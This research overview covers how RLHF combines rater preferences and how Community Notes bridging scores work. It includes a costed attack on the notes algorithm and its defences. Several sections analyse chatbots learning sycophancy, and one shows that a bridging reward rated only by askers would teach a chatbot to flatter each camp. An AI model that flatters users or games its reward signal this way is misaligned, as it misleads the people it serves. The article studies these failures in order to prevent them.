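Relaxing any one of these assumptions can remove the reason to lie. With only two answers, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. A rule can also use chance, for instance by following one rater picked at random, which in the business example gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time. Preferences may also have a simple structure. If each person has an ideal answer length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it, nobody gains by lying when the rule picks the median of the stated ideals. Someone who wants a longer answer than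 the median can't move it by exaggerating, because they are already counted on the long side.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to training. In one of its examples, two raters each care about a single feature, say warmth for the first and accuracy for the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 for warmth and 0 for accuracy. If both raters are honest, their ratings add up to 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. With more raters, a single dishonest one can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

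Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if a rule always makes honesty every rater's best strategy, its worst-case average benefit is at most 1/k of the best achievable, where k is the number of raters, or 1% for 100 raters.

One method makes lying nearly useless without ruling it out entirely. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median value for each feature across raters. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. The most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of ratings from each person. The method works only if the policy can adjust each feature independently, which may be hard for features such as warmth and agreement.

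The method looks impractical for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public. It guarantees an upper limit on lost benefit, but part of that limit grows with k√(d/n). With 1,000 raters (k) and ten features (d), each person would have to supply about ten million ratings (n) to bring that term down to 1. The true loss may be much smaller than the limit, but most users rate only a few answers, if any. The guarantee also relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many raters. In the business example the median is +1 and the mean is −1.4, so the method would choose the agreeable answer even if everybody told the truth.

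*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that holding a separate vote on each choice the deployed model faces also removes the incentive to lie. Each vote is between two answers and counts only which one a person prefers, so exaggeration achieves nothing. But this also means the vote ignores the forty's larger losses. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead proposes adjusting raters' weights over time so that honest feedback earns more influence or payment. That seems better suited to paid workers who rate regularly than to members of the public who press a button once.

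### Protecting the worst-off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains one chatbot to maximize the average reward of the lowest-scoring group, minus a KL penalty. In the business example, this protects the forty. It would do the same if they numbered only four, or if the other people gained 4 each instead of 1, which some people would consider a fault and others the reason to use the rule.

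The developer also has to decide where to set zero for each group, because Bradley-Terry training reveals only the gaps between answers, not how one group's scores compare with another's. If the candid answer counts as 0 for every group, the rule always chooses it. If the developer instead measures how far each group's score falls below that of its favourite answer, the rule gives the agreeable answer one time in six, which leaves both groups short by 5/6. The developer can't tell from the ratings which version is right.

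The worst-off rule is also easy to manipulate if it applies to individuals, because one person who claims an enormous loss can decide the result. Applying it to groups dilutes a single person's lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that MaxMin-RLHF still rewards misreporting. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly note that giving extra weight to strong feelings would have helped the low-income students, but that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

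A limit on harm is a compromise between the mean and the worst-off rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses. Suppose the forty lost only 1 from the agreeable answer instead of 5. That answer would then have the higher mean, by 0.2, but if no one's average loss could exceed 0.25, the chatbot could give it at most one time in four. Their method assumes that the company has an accurate estimate of each person's preferences.

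A company that doesn't know which groups exist can at least look for answers that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible values for each answer instead of one score. In their training data, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but nothing in the data showed which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. The two groups had followed different instructions, which probably made their disagreement easier to detect than differences of taste among users.

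### Separate models for groups and individuals

Giving the sixty the agreeable answer and the forty the candid one is better than giving everyone the same answer. The average gain over giving everyone the candid answer is 0.6. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to tailor answers like this. A developer can group people by demographics or past choices and train a reward model for each group. A developer can also build a reward model for each user, usually by placing the user on a few shared dimensions, because hardly anyone leaves enough ratings to train a model from scratch.

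If the chatbot misjudges a share e of each group, the average gain falls to 0.6 − 2.6e, which reaches zero when e is 23%. Above that error rate, giving everyone the candid answer would be better. A company could reduce the risk by showing both answers and letting people choose, though this would give them more to read.

Personal models also limit a brigade's damage to the brigaders' own chatbots, but group models can make the damage worse. Ten brigaders among 100 honest raters raised the mean from 0.5 to 0.545, but ten who join a group with 20 honest members raise it to 0.667.

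The main objection is that a model of what one person likes may learn to flatter that person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personalisation (giving an assistant a user's profile or earlier conversations) increased sycophancy more than anything else they measured at deployment. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more agreement when models had a stored profile of the user, though user context didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. Both studies varied the user information given to a finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about personal reward models. But training a reward model on one person's approval encourages agreement even more directly, with no other raters to offset it.

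### When every rater has the same bias

So far the 100 people have known what each answer was worth to them. Suppose instead that the agreeable answer is really worth 0.5 less than the candid one to every person, but they enjoy hearing it and so rate it 1 point too high. They all report that it is 0.5 better. The mean and median are both +0.5, the vote is unanimous, the Borda count is 100%, and the worst-off person appears to gain 0.5. Personal models would give everyone the agreeable answer. Any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality must choose it, because everyone prefers it.

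No other rule that uses only the ratings could do better. A second population, in which nobody is biased and the agreeable answer really is worth 0.5 more to everyone, would produce identical ratings. Any such rule has to treat the two populations alike, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that they are right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about people who rate under the same conditions. If the conditions push all their judgements in one direction, a quality check that removes raters who disagree with the rest leaves the bias in place.

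Raters may also disagree with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent ratings had not cancelled out. Choosing whose ratings to count can matter as much as choosing the rule that combines them. But checking raters for consistency doesn't remove a shared bias either, because people can be consistent in liking flattery.

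Correcting a bias that raters share takes information from outside the ratings. Hindsight ratings add information about what happened after the advice, and the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose adds a judgement about whether the user was mistaken. An aggregation rule can help only with the part of a bias that differs between raters, and bridging scores are meant to use that difference.

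## How bridging algorithms score agreement across opposing groups

A *bridging score* is high only when people who usually disagree with each other rate an item well. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if its bridging score is high enough. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems. X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so researchers can study this method in far more detail than they can study how companies use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbot answers.

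Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another tends to doubt it. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, argue that a note only the believers like probably doesn't correct the claim, while a note only the doubters like won't change the believers' minds. A note that both groups like is more likely to be correct and persuasive. This argument assumes that at least one group sees the mistake, since agreement between groups that share a mistake offers no protection against it.

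### The formula behind Community Notes

Community Notes began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and at first a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful. Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm in February 2022, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" one as 0. (X now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5.) The algorithm predicts every rating with one formula:

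predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The average is a single number for the whole system, and leniency is how generous a particular rater tends to be. A rater's viewpoint is a position on a line with zero in the middle, and a note's slant measures which end of that line it appeals to. If a note has a slant of 0.4, the last term adds 0.4 for a rater at viewpoint 1 and subtracts 0.4 for a rater at −1. The note's score is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

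The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to fit the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. This technique, called *matrix factorization*, comes from recommender systems. A film service uses the viewpoint term to find films that suit each viewer, while Community Notes uses it to set aside the approval that a rater's viewpoint would predict.

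Once the algorithm has each rater's viewpoint and leniency, finding a note's slant and score is like fitting a straight line to a graph of its ratings. The horizontal axis is the rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis is the rating minus the average and the rater's leniency. The slope of the line is the note's slant, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note's score.

### Two notes with almost the same average

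Suppose 80% of the raters have viewpoint 1 and the other 20% have viewpoint −1. This example leaves out the penalties in the fit for now.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp rating it helpful | 90% | 75% |
| Second camp rating it helpful | 10% | 75% |
| Average over all raters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Slant | 0.40 | 0 |
| Camp-neutral level | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Note A's line runs from 0.9 at one end to 0.1 at the other, passing through 0.5 in the middle. Note B's line is flat. The averages barely differ, and a majority vote or a median would accept both notes. If the first camp grew to 90% of the raters, note A's average would rise to 0.82 and overtake note B's, but its camp-neutral level would still be 0.50, so a brigade gains nothing by adding raters from only one camp.

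To turn these levels into scores, the algorithm subtracts the average and the raters' leniency. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, sets each at 0.17 for its calculations. With those values, note A scores 0.16 and note B scores 0.41. X requires a score of at least 0.40, so only note B passes.

One camp can still block a note. If everyone in the second camp rejected note B, its level would drop to about 0.38 and it would fail, even though 60% of all raters approved of it.

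### Penalties and thresholds

The algorithm chooses the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (average² + leniency² + score²) + 0.03 × (viewpoint² + slant²)

The penalties discourage large numbers, which would otherwise let the model fit chance patterns in notes and raters with little data. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on slants, so the model accounts for approval through slant where possible.

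This matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose everyone who rates it has a viewpoint of 0.5 and calls it helpful. Their ratings can't show whether the note is good or just slanted their way, so the penalties determine the split, with 56% of the approval going to slant and 44% to the score. The average and leniency account for 0.17 each, which leaves only 0.66 to divide, so the score can't exceed about 0.29 however many such people rate the note. For raters at viewpoint 1, the limit is 0.11. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

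A note is labeled "helpful" if it scores 0.40 or more, "not helpful" if it scores −0.08 or less, and "needs more ratings" if it scores in between. X has since added other conditions, including a limit on how slanted a published note can be.

In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. A rater's record counted only the first five ratings on each note, and only if they came within the note's first 48 hours, so that nobody could earn a good record by copying a published result. These limits are a sensible precaution, but the 66% filter, like other trust weights, can exclude honest dissenters.

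### Whether bridging picks better notes

To test the algorithm, the Birdwatch team surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, showing them misleading tweets with or without notes. Those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Compared with the baselines, bridging also raised the share of people who found the notes helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

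That comparison probably overstates the benefit of bridging, because the team used the same survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates. A new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%. The later survey is better evidence that the notes work, but it had no notes from the old rule for comparison, and it included some notes that scored too low for public display. A partisan gap also remained, with nearly 80% of Democrats finding the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

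The surveys measured whether people agreed with a summary of the tweet's claim. When the team asked instead whether the tweet was accurate, the notes had no clear effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept the correction but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, studied 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors over several months before and after the rule changed. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. A measure of how cleanly their ratings of each other split them into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors disagreed more often, though their disagreements followed the division between camps less closely.

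The same pattern appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers alone don't explain it, though other changes on the platform might. Bertani and colleagues also asked ten outsiders to judge 160 notes, half from each period. The later notes scored an average of 28.8, against 15.5 for the earlier ones, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The evidence that bridging selects notes with broader appeal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it selects more accurate ones.

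### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

When Twitter showed notes to a random subset of users, those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Later studies cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%.

*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no statistically significant effect of the programme's expansion on likes or retweets of misleading posts, and suggests that delay is a likely reason. Notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte, while Bertani and colleagues estimate the half-life of reposts at about six hours.

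These findings are compatible. Laprevotte cites evidence that about 80% of the engagement with a post happens before its note appears. If the note then cuts the remaining reshares by 45–62%, it prevents only 9–12% of the total. Bertani and colleagues add that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. Averaged over all the posts that volunteers tried to correct, the reduction would be between 1% and 2%, which a study of the whole platform could easily miss.

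X has tried to reach people who saw a post before its note. It notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to the post, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would send these users a chat message as well, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note* (2026). These alerts may correct some people's beliefs, but they can't undo the reposts.

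### Notes that never get a decision

In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, X had labelled 7.9% of 1.85 million notes helpful and 4.0% not helpful. The other 88.1% were undecided, even though 60% of all ratings were "helpful". The share of notes that X publishes has stayed low. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, in the seven months to March 2026, 8.9% of notes by people and 18.0% of notes by AI accounts, which X had by then allowed to take part, reached that status.

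Many undecided notes deserve to stay unpublished. Laprevotte tried to separate those from notes that simply lack ratings. If a note has k ratings, its score is

score = average surplus × k / (k + 9)

The surplus is the part of a rating that the average, leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The 9 comes from the penalty and equals 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. The penalty has the same effect as nine extra people rating the note and finding nothing helpful in it. Their influence shrinks as real ratings arrive, so whether a note reaches the 0.40 threshold depends on the number of ratings as well as their quality.

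Using 0.17 each for the average and leniency again, a note that both camps like equally would need roughly this many ratings to pass:

| Share of each camp rating it helpful | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 360 |
| 79% | 72 |
| 84% | 36 |
| 94% | 18 |

Note B, which passed when we ignored the penalties, would need about 360 ratings. The typical note gets far fewer.

Laprevotte found 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition except the score, and calculated that 33.7% of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Most of those ratings will never come, and 44% of the older notes in this group received no more from qualified raters after the first day. The calculation also assumes that later raters would agree with earlier ones, but early raters may well be unusual.

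A rule that requires many ratings hurts small language communities most. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, about half the overall median. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the publication rate for Greek notes was 11.7%. Recruiting more Greek raters would therefore help more than changing the standard they apply.

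Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as that for five notes X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, which count support, opposition, raters and strongly partisan raters separately on each side. The note must also do better than rejected notes and withstand one more strong objection. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, adding this rule to X's own would have published 39% more notes. When both rules published the same note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a small gain compared with a 26-hour delay.

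Laprevotte checked the quality of the added notes using ratings from contributors whom X had chosen at random and asked to rate notes. These contributors approved of the added notes 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published. The rule would also make it easier for attackers to get notes published but harder for them to suppress notes. Five established accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%, while one account could suppress 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%.

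X also relaxed its own system in late 2025 by adding a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, links that change to criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

### A second line of disagreement

The algorithm places everyone on a single line, which mostly matches left and right in politics, but two people with the same politics may still disagree about whether to trust health agencies or major newspapers. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model with different numbers of viewpoints per rater and predicting ratings they had held back.

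| Viewpoints per rater | Typical prediction error (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

Adding a second viewpoint noticeably improves predictions of ratings, but adding a third hardly helps. To check that the second viewpoint didn't just reflect certain subjects, the researchers estimated raters' viewpoints from notes that weren't about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those estimates to predict ratings of notes that were. The second viewpoint improved these predictions even more than the first did.

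Bridging doesn't stop a larger group from winning by numbers on a divide that the model leaves out. Suppose the earlier example also has a note C, which 90% of people who trust institutions find helpful, but only 30% of those who don't. The split is the same in both political camps, so note C looks neutral on the left–right line, and its level is the average over everyone who rated it. With equal numbers of trusting and distrusting raters, the level is 0.60. If 80% of the raters are trusting, it rises to 0.78, higher than note B's. A model with a second line for trust would keep it at 0.60.

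In X's data, notes that don't divide left and right much but strongly divide people along a second line usually go unpublished. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that least divided left and right, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and grouped them by how strongly they divided people along the second line. X had published 71.5% of the least divisive group and 11.7% of the most divisive.

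X's current rule would still reject these notes if X added a second line, because they also had low scores in the two-line model. X would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which is looser.

It is also uncertain what the second line measures. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions because of the subjects at its ends, but they had no direct measure of anyone's trust. Part of the line may reflect region or language. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with more lines may start rewarding agreement between people who differ over tone or humour, which doesn't indicate that a note is accurate. The held-out tests are good evidence that one line leaves something out, but they don't establish that using two would lead to better notes being chosen.

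### False consensus

Bridging makes it harder for one camp to win by outnumbering the others, but it has to infer the camps from people's past ratings. A coordinated group can exploit this by making its accounts appear to disagree with each other. Selvam and colleagues tested how effective this could be using a copy of the core algorithm and X's public data, without altering any notes on the live site.

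The analysis covered notes less than two weeks old, because X fixes a note's status after that. Among notes scoring below the median, up to 10.7% could pass the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten added ratings, or 7.0% if the false accounts could imitate only a narrower range of viewpoints. But in the lowest-scoring quarter of notes, at most 1.0% could pass with so few ratings, and no note scoring below −0.05 could. The attack is therefore most useful for notes that people disagree about or haven't rated enough, which make up a large share of undecided notes.

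The estimated cost is about $30 a note, which covers ten accounts with a $3-a-month phone plan each, plus 50 cents for the time spent casting the ten votes. The group could reuse its accounts on other notes, although that would make them easier to detect. The estimate leaves out X's other safeguards and the extra ratings a note attracts once the public can see it, which might get the note removed again.

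The researchers also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The score is the height of a fitted line at viewpoint zero, and there may be few ratings near that point, so a low rating elsewhere can tilt the line and raise it at zero. This happens only with certain patterns of earlier ratings, but it is awkward because users expect a low rating to lower the score. Laprevotte found that, conversely, a weakly favourable rating can push a note that has just passed the threshold back below it.

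Known campaigns have used a cruder method. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a particular note "not helpful". The note had already reached helpful status, which it lost after about a day. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel and another urged subscribers to rate notes. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal brought the note down, but the tactic makes sense because disapproval from one side is enough to block a note, so coordinated raters don't have to pose as people with other views. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

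### Safeguards against false consensus

X adds several checks to the core algorithm. One detects accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and X may then discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them. Another recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. These checks work better against a group that reuses its accounts than against one that attacks a single note. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line, but a group that can imitate both sides will meet that condition.

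*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes adding a measure of each rater's quality to the model, so that informative raters count for more. This weighting has the same strengths and weaknesses as other trust weights.

The most promising safeguard relies on solicited ratings. X asks some contributors to rate notes and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ by too much, X doesn't publish the note. Other people can still rate any note, so the check doesn't reduce the total number of ratings. Selvam and colleagues developed the check in response to their own results.

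If X asks 1% of contributors about a note, a group that needs ten solicited ratings must control about 1,000 accounts, and the estimated cost rises from $30 to about $3,000. The $3,000 figure comes from the cost model and assumes that X samples accounts at random. An organisation with a strong interest in one note might still pay that much, but attacking hundreds of notes would be expensive and conspicuous.

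Small samples limit how sensitive the check can be. If 75% of all contributors would approve of a note, the approval rate among ten chosen at random will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. X therefore has to either tolerate fairly large differences between the two scores or hold back many good notes. Asking more people would make the check more precise, but it would further delay notes that already arrive late.

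## Using bridging scores to train a chatbot

Community Notes uses bridging to choose among finished notes. To train a chatbot this way, a developer would use the bridging score as a reward, which would make the chatbot more likely to give answers that opposing camps both like. But many people rate the same note, while a chatbot's answer usually has only one rater, the person it was written for.

### One rating can't separate quality from viewpoint

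Suppose a user with viewpoint 1 gives an answer a thumbs-up, which counts as 1. If the average and the user's leniency account for 0.34 of it, the answer's score and slant have to account for the other 0.66. A score of 0.66 with no slant fits exactly, but so does a score of 0 with a slant of 0.66. If we ignore the penalties, a second rating from a user with viewpoint −1 would determine both the score and the slant. Another thumbs-up would give a score of 0.66 and no slant, and a thumbs-down would give a score of 0.16 and a slant of 0.50.

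Under Laprevotte's formula, which includes the penalties in Community Notes, a single thumbs-up could raise an answer's score to only about 0.07, far below the 0.40 threshold for a note. Weaker penalties would allow a higher score, but the company still wouldn't know why the user liked the answer. The same would be true for every answer if a million users each rated a different one.

The most direct remedy is to have many people rate the same answers, but ordinary datasets rarely include such ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating from 1,500 people in many countries to a profile of the rater, but only one person rated the answers to each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.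 For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers.

Ten raters are too few to measure an answer's support precisely, though they can reveal that it divides people. If five people from each camp rate an answer that 75% of their camp would approve of, the approval rate observed in each camp will typically be off by about 19 percentage points. A developer would therefore use such data to train a reward model across thousands of prompts rather than rely on the score of any one answer.

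The answers also have to differ in ways that people care about. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, showing each person 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected traditional or secular values. Answers from the 21 chatbots in the study varied much less. When a chatbot wrote four separate answers to a prompt, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%.

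Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on both kinds of answers, using an AI judge to pick the answer that better matched a chosen value. The models trained on the more varied answers beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons, while those trained on the less varied answers did little better than chance. The same judge chose the training labels and the winners, but the result is still good evidence that near-identical answers hide people's disagreements. The researchers trained each model towards one side of a divide, so the experiment doesn't test bridging.

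A company could also group similar answers from private chats and give each group a single score. If 10,000 users ask whether to repot an orchid in winter, many will get nearly the same advice. The company would have to group answers by what they say, not just by question. Otherwise, it could combine an answer that praised a policy, given to supporters, with one that condemned the policy, given to opponents, and conclude that both sides liked the same answer.

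### A reward model that includes the rater's viewpoint

A more flexible remedy is to train a reward model that predicts how a particular kind of person would rate an answer:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + score(x, y) + (rater's viewpoint × slant(x, y))

This is the Community Notes formula, except that a neural network computes the score and slant from the conversation x and the answer y. Ratings of one answer also help the network score similar answers, so no single answer needs many raters. The developer can then use score(x, y) as the reward, even for an answer nobody has rated.

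*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of this for AI systems that write notes, called *reinforcement learning from community feedback* (RLCF), but didn't train a model. A reward model would predict how various kinds of users would rate a note. The system would calculate the note's expected bridging score from those predictions and use it to train the AI writer.

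To learn someone's viewpoint, the company needs several ratings from that person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, represents each rater by a few weights on reward components that all raters share, and cites evidence that about ten comparisons are enough to estimate them. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, but most chatbot users never rate anything.

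Predictions may also be least accurate when people disagree, which is when bridging relies on them most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models' scores matched human ratings much less closely when annotators disagreed. The researchers suggest this is because developers mostly train reward models on examples that people agree about.

### How flattery can earn a high bridging score

Bridging gives a lower score to an answer that pleases one camp and annoys the other. A chatbot can avoid this penalty by giving users in each camp the answer they want. Suppose users from two equally large camps ask whether rent control works and mention which side they are on. One chatbot always supports rent control, another gives everyone the same candid account of the evidence, and a third agrees with whoever is asking. The camp-neutral level is the average of the two camps' approval rates.

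| Chatbot | Approval by supporters who asked | Approval by opponents who asked | Camp-neutral level if only askers rate | Camp-neutral level if both camps rate every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports rent control | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives everyone the candid answer | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agrees with whoever is asking | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

If only the users who asked the questions rate the answers, the flattering chatbot easily scores highest. Users at both ends of the line like answers that agree with them, so a reward model would count agreement towards the bridging score rather than the slant. Training on that score would then teach the chatbot to flatter everyone. A note on X can't do this because every reader sees the same text.

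The result changes when people also rate answers given to the other camp. An answer that praises rent control to a supporter gets 90% approval from supporters and 10% from opponents. For an answer that tells an opponent rent control is bad, these percentages are reversed. Both answers have a camp-neutral level of 50%, so the candid answer scores higher.

The company has to keep the ratings of the two flattering answers separate. If it pools them, and a share c of each camp's ratings are for answers given to the other camp, each camp's approval of the flattering chatbot is 0.9 − 0.8c. This is below the candid chatbot's 0.7 only if c is more than a quarter.

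Users don't normally see other people's chats, so the company would have to ask for these ratings. It could protect privacy by writing its own prompts and asking each question once from each side. It would also have to show raters the asker's stated opinion, or they couldn't tell whether the chatbot was just agreeing with it.

Bridging scores work less well against flattery that has nothing to do with the divide. If a user asks whether a bad poem is ready to publish, supporters and opponents of rent control may both notice that the chatbot's praise is undeserved. They would notice because they didn't write the poem, so any independent rater would do just as well. But independent raters know less about what the user needed than the user does.

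*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses AI judges instead of raters from both camps. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 prompts, half of which tested whether it treated the political left and right alike. A balanced answer earned 4 points for even-handedness, a slightly biased one 2 and a strongly biased one 1. A similar reward might discourage a chatbot from agreeing with each side in turn, but only if the judge can recognise a balanced answer.

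### AI note writers on X

The closest thing to RLCF in use is CN Grok, a version of X's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. X's Community Notes team uses it in an automated system called the Community Writer (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Both CN Grok and an ordinary Grok model draft notes. Another specially trained model predicts which drafts will earn helpful status, and the system discards those that are unlikely to. After submitting a note, the system keeps checking its ratings and may delete the note after as few as three ratings.

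In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. So an AI system can meet a bridging standard on a large scale. It is less clear how much the training helped, because these totals include notes from the ordinary model and benefit from the filtering and deletion. Miller and colleagues describe the training signal only as what people had previously found helpful, which may not mean the bridging score.

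(The name RLCF has also acquired a second meaning. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on scientific citations, which doesn't require agreement between opposing groups.)

An AI writer can also do well without training on ratings. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one by giving instructions to existing models. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes at least as highly as the human ones, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

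Of these AI notes, 13% reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, and its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 vs. 0.18). Raters were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

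R Street Institute found that AI writers overall used 304 ratings for each successful note, compared with 908 for human writers. This matters because contributors have limited time, and a shortage of ratings has already held back another use of AI. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions, without being trained on them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Revisions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But the notes still reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because they received too few ratings. X treats each revision as a new note, so an improved version has to collect its own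 ratings.

All of this is only indirect evidence about chatbots. Each note has a single text and may have dozens of raters, so an AI note writer faces neither of the problems that make bridging difficult in private chats.

### Using bridging to select text

A developer can also use bridging to choose among answers without changing the model that writes them. For example, in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of each other's, and software estimated the missing votes. The organisers then selected statements using two scores, the statement's lowest level of agreement in any group and the Community Notes formula. A language model combined and reworded the selected statements, experts reviewed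 them, and the participants voted again. Every final statement had at least 84% support on each side.

The final vote is strong evidence that the method found agreement among these people, despite a war. But peacebuilders are probably more willing than most people to look for common ground, and without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the selection method contributed.

Freedman's system selects a chatbot's answers in a similar way. The chatbot writes several candidates, and each reward model in a "jury" ranks them on behalf of one rater. An instant-runoff vote then picks the winner, so adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the result. The vote doesn't require agreement between camps, but a developer could replace it with a bridging rule. Freedman tested the system only with simulated raters.

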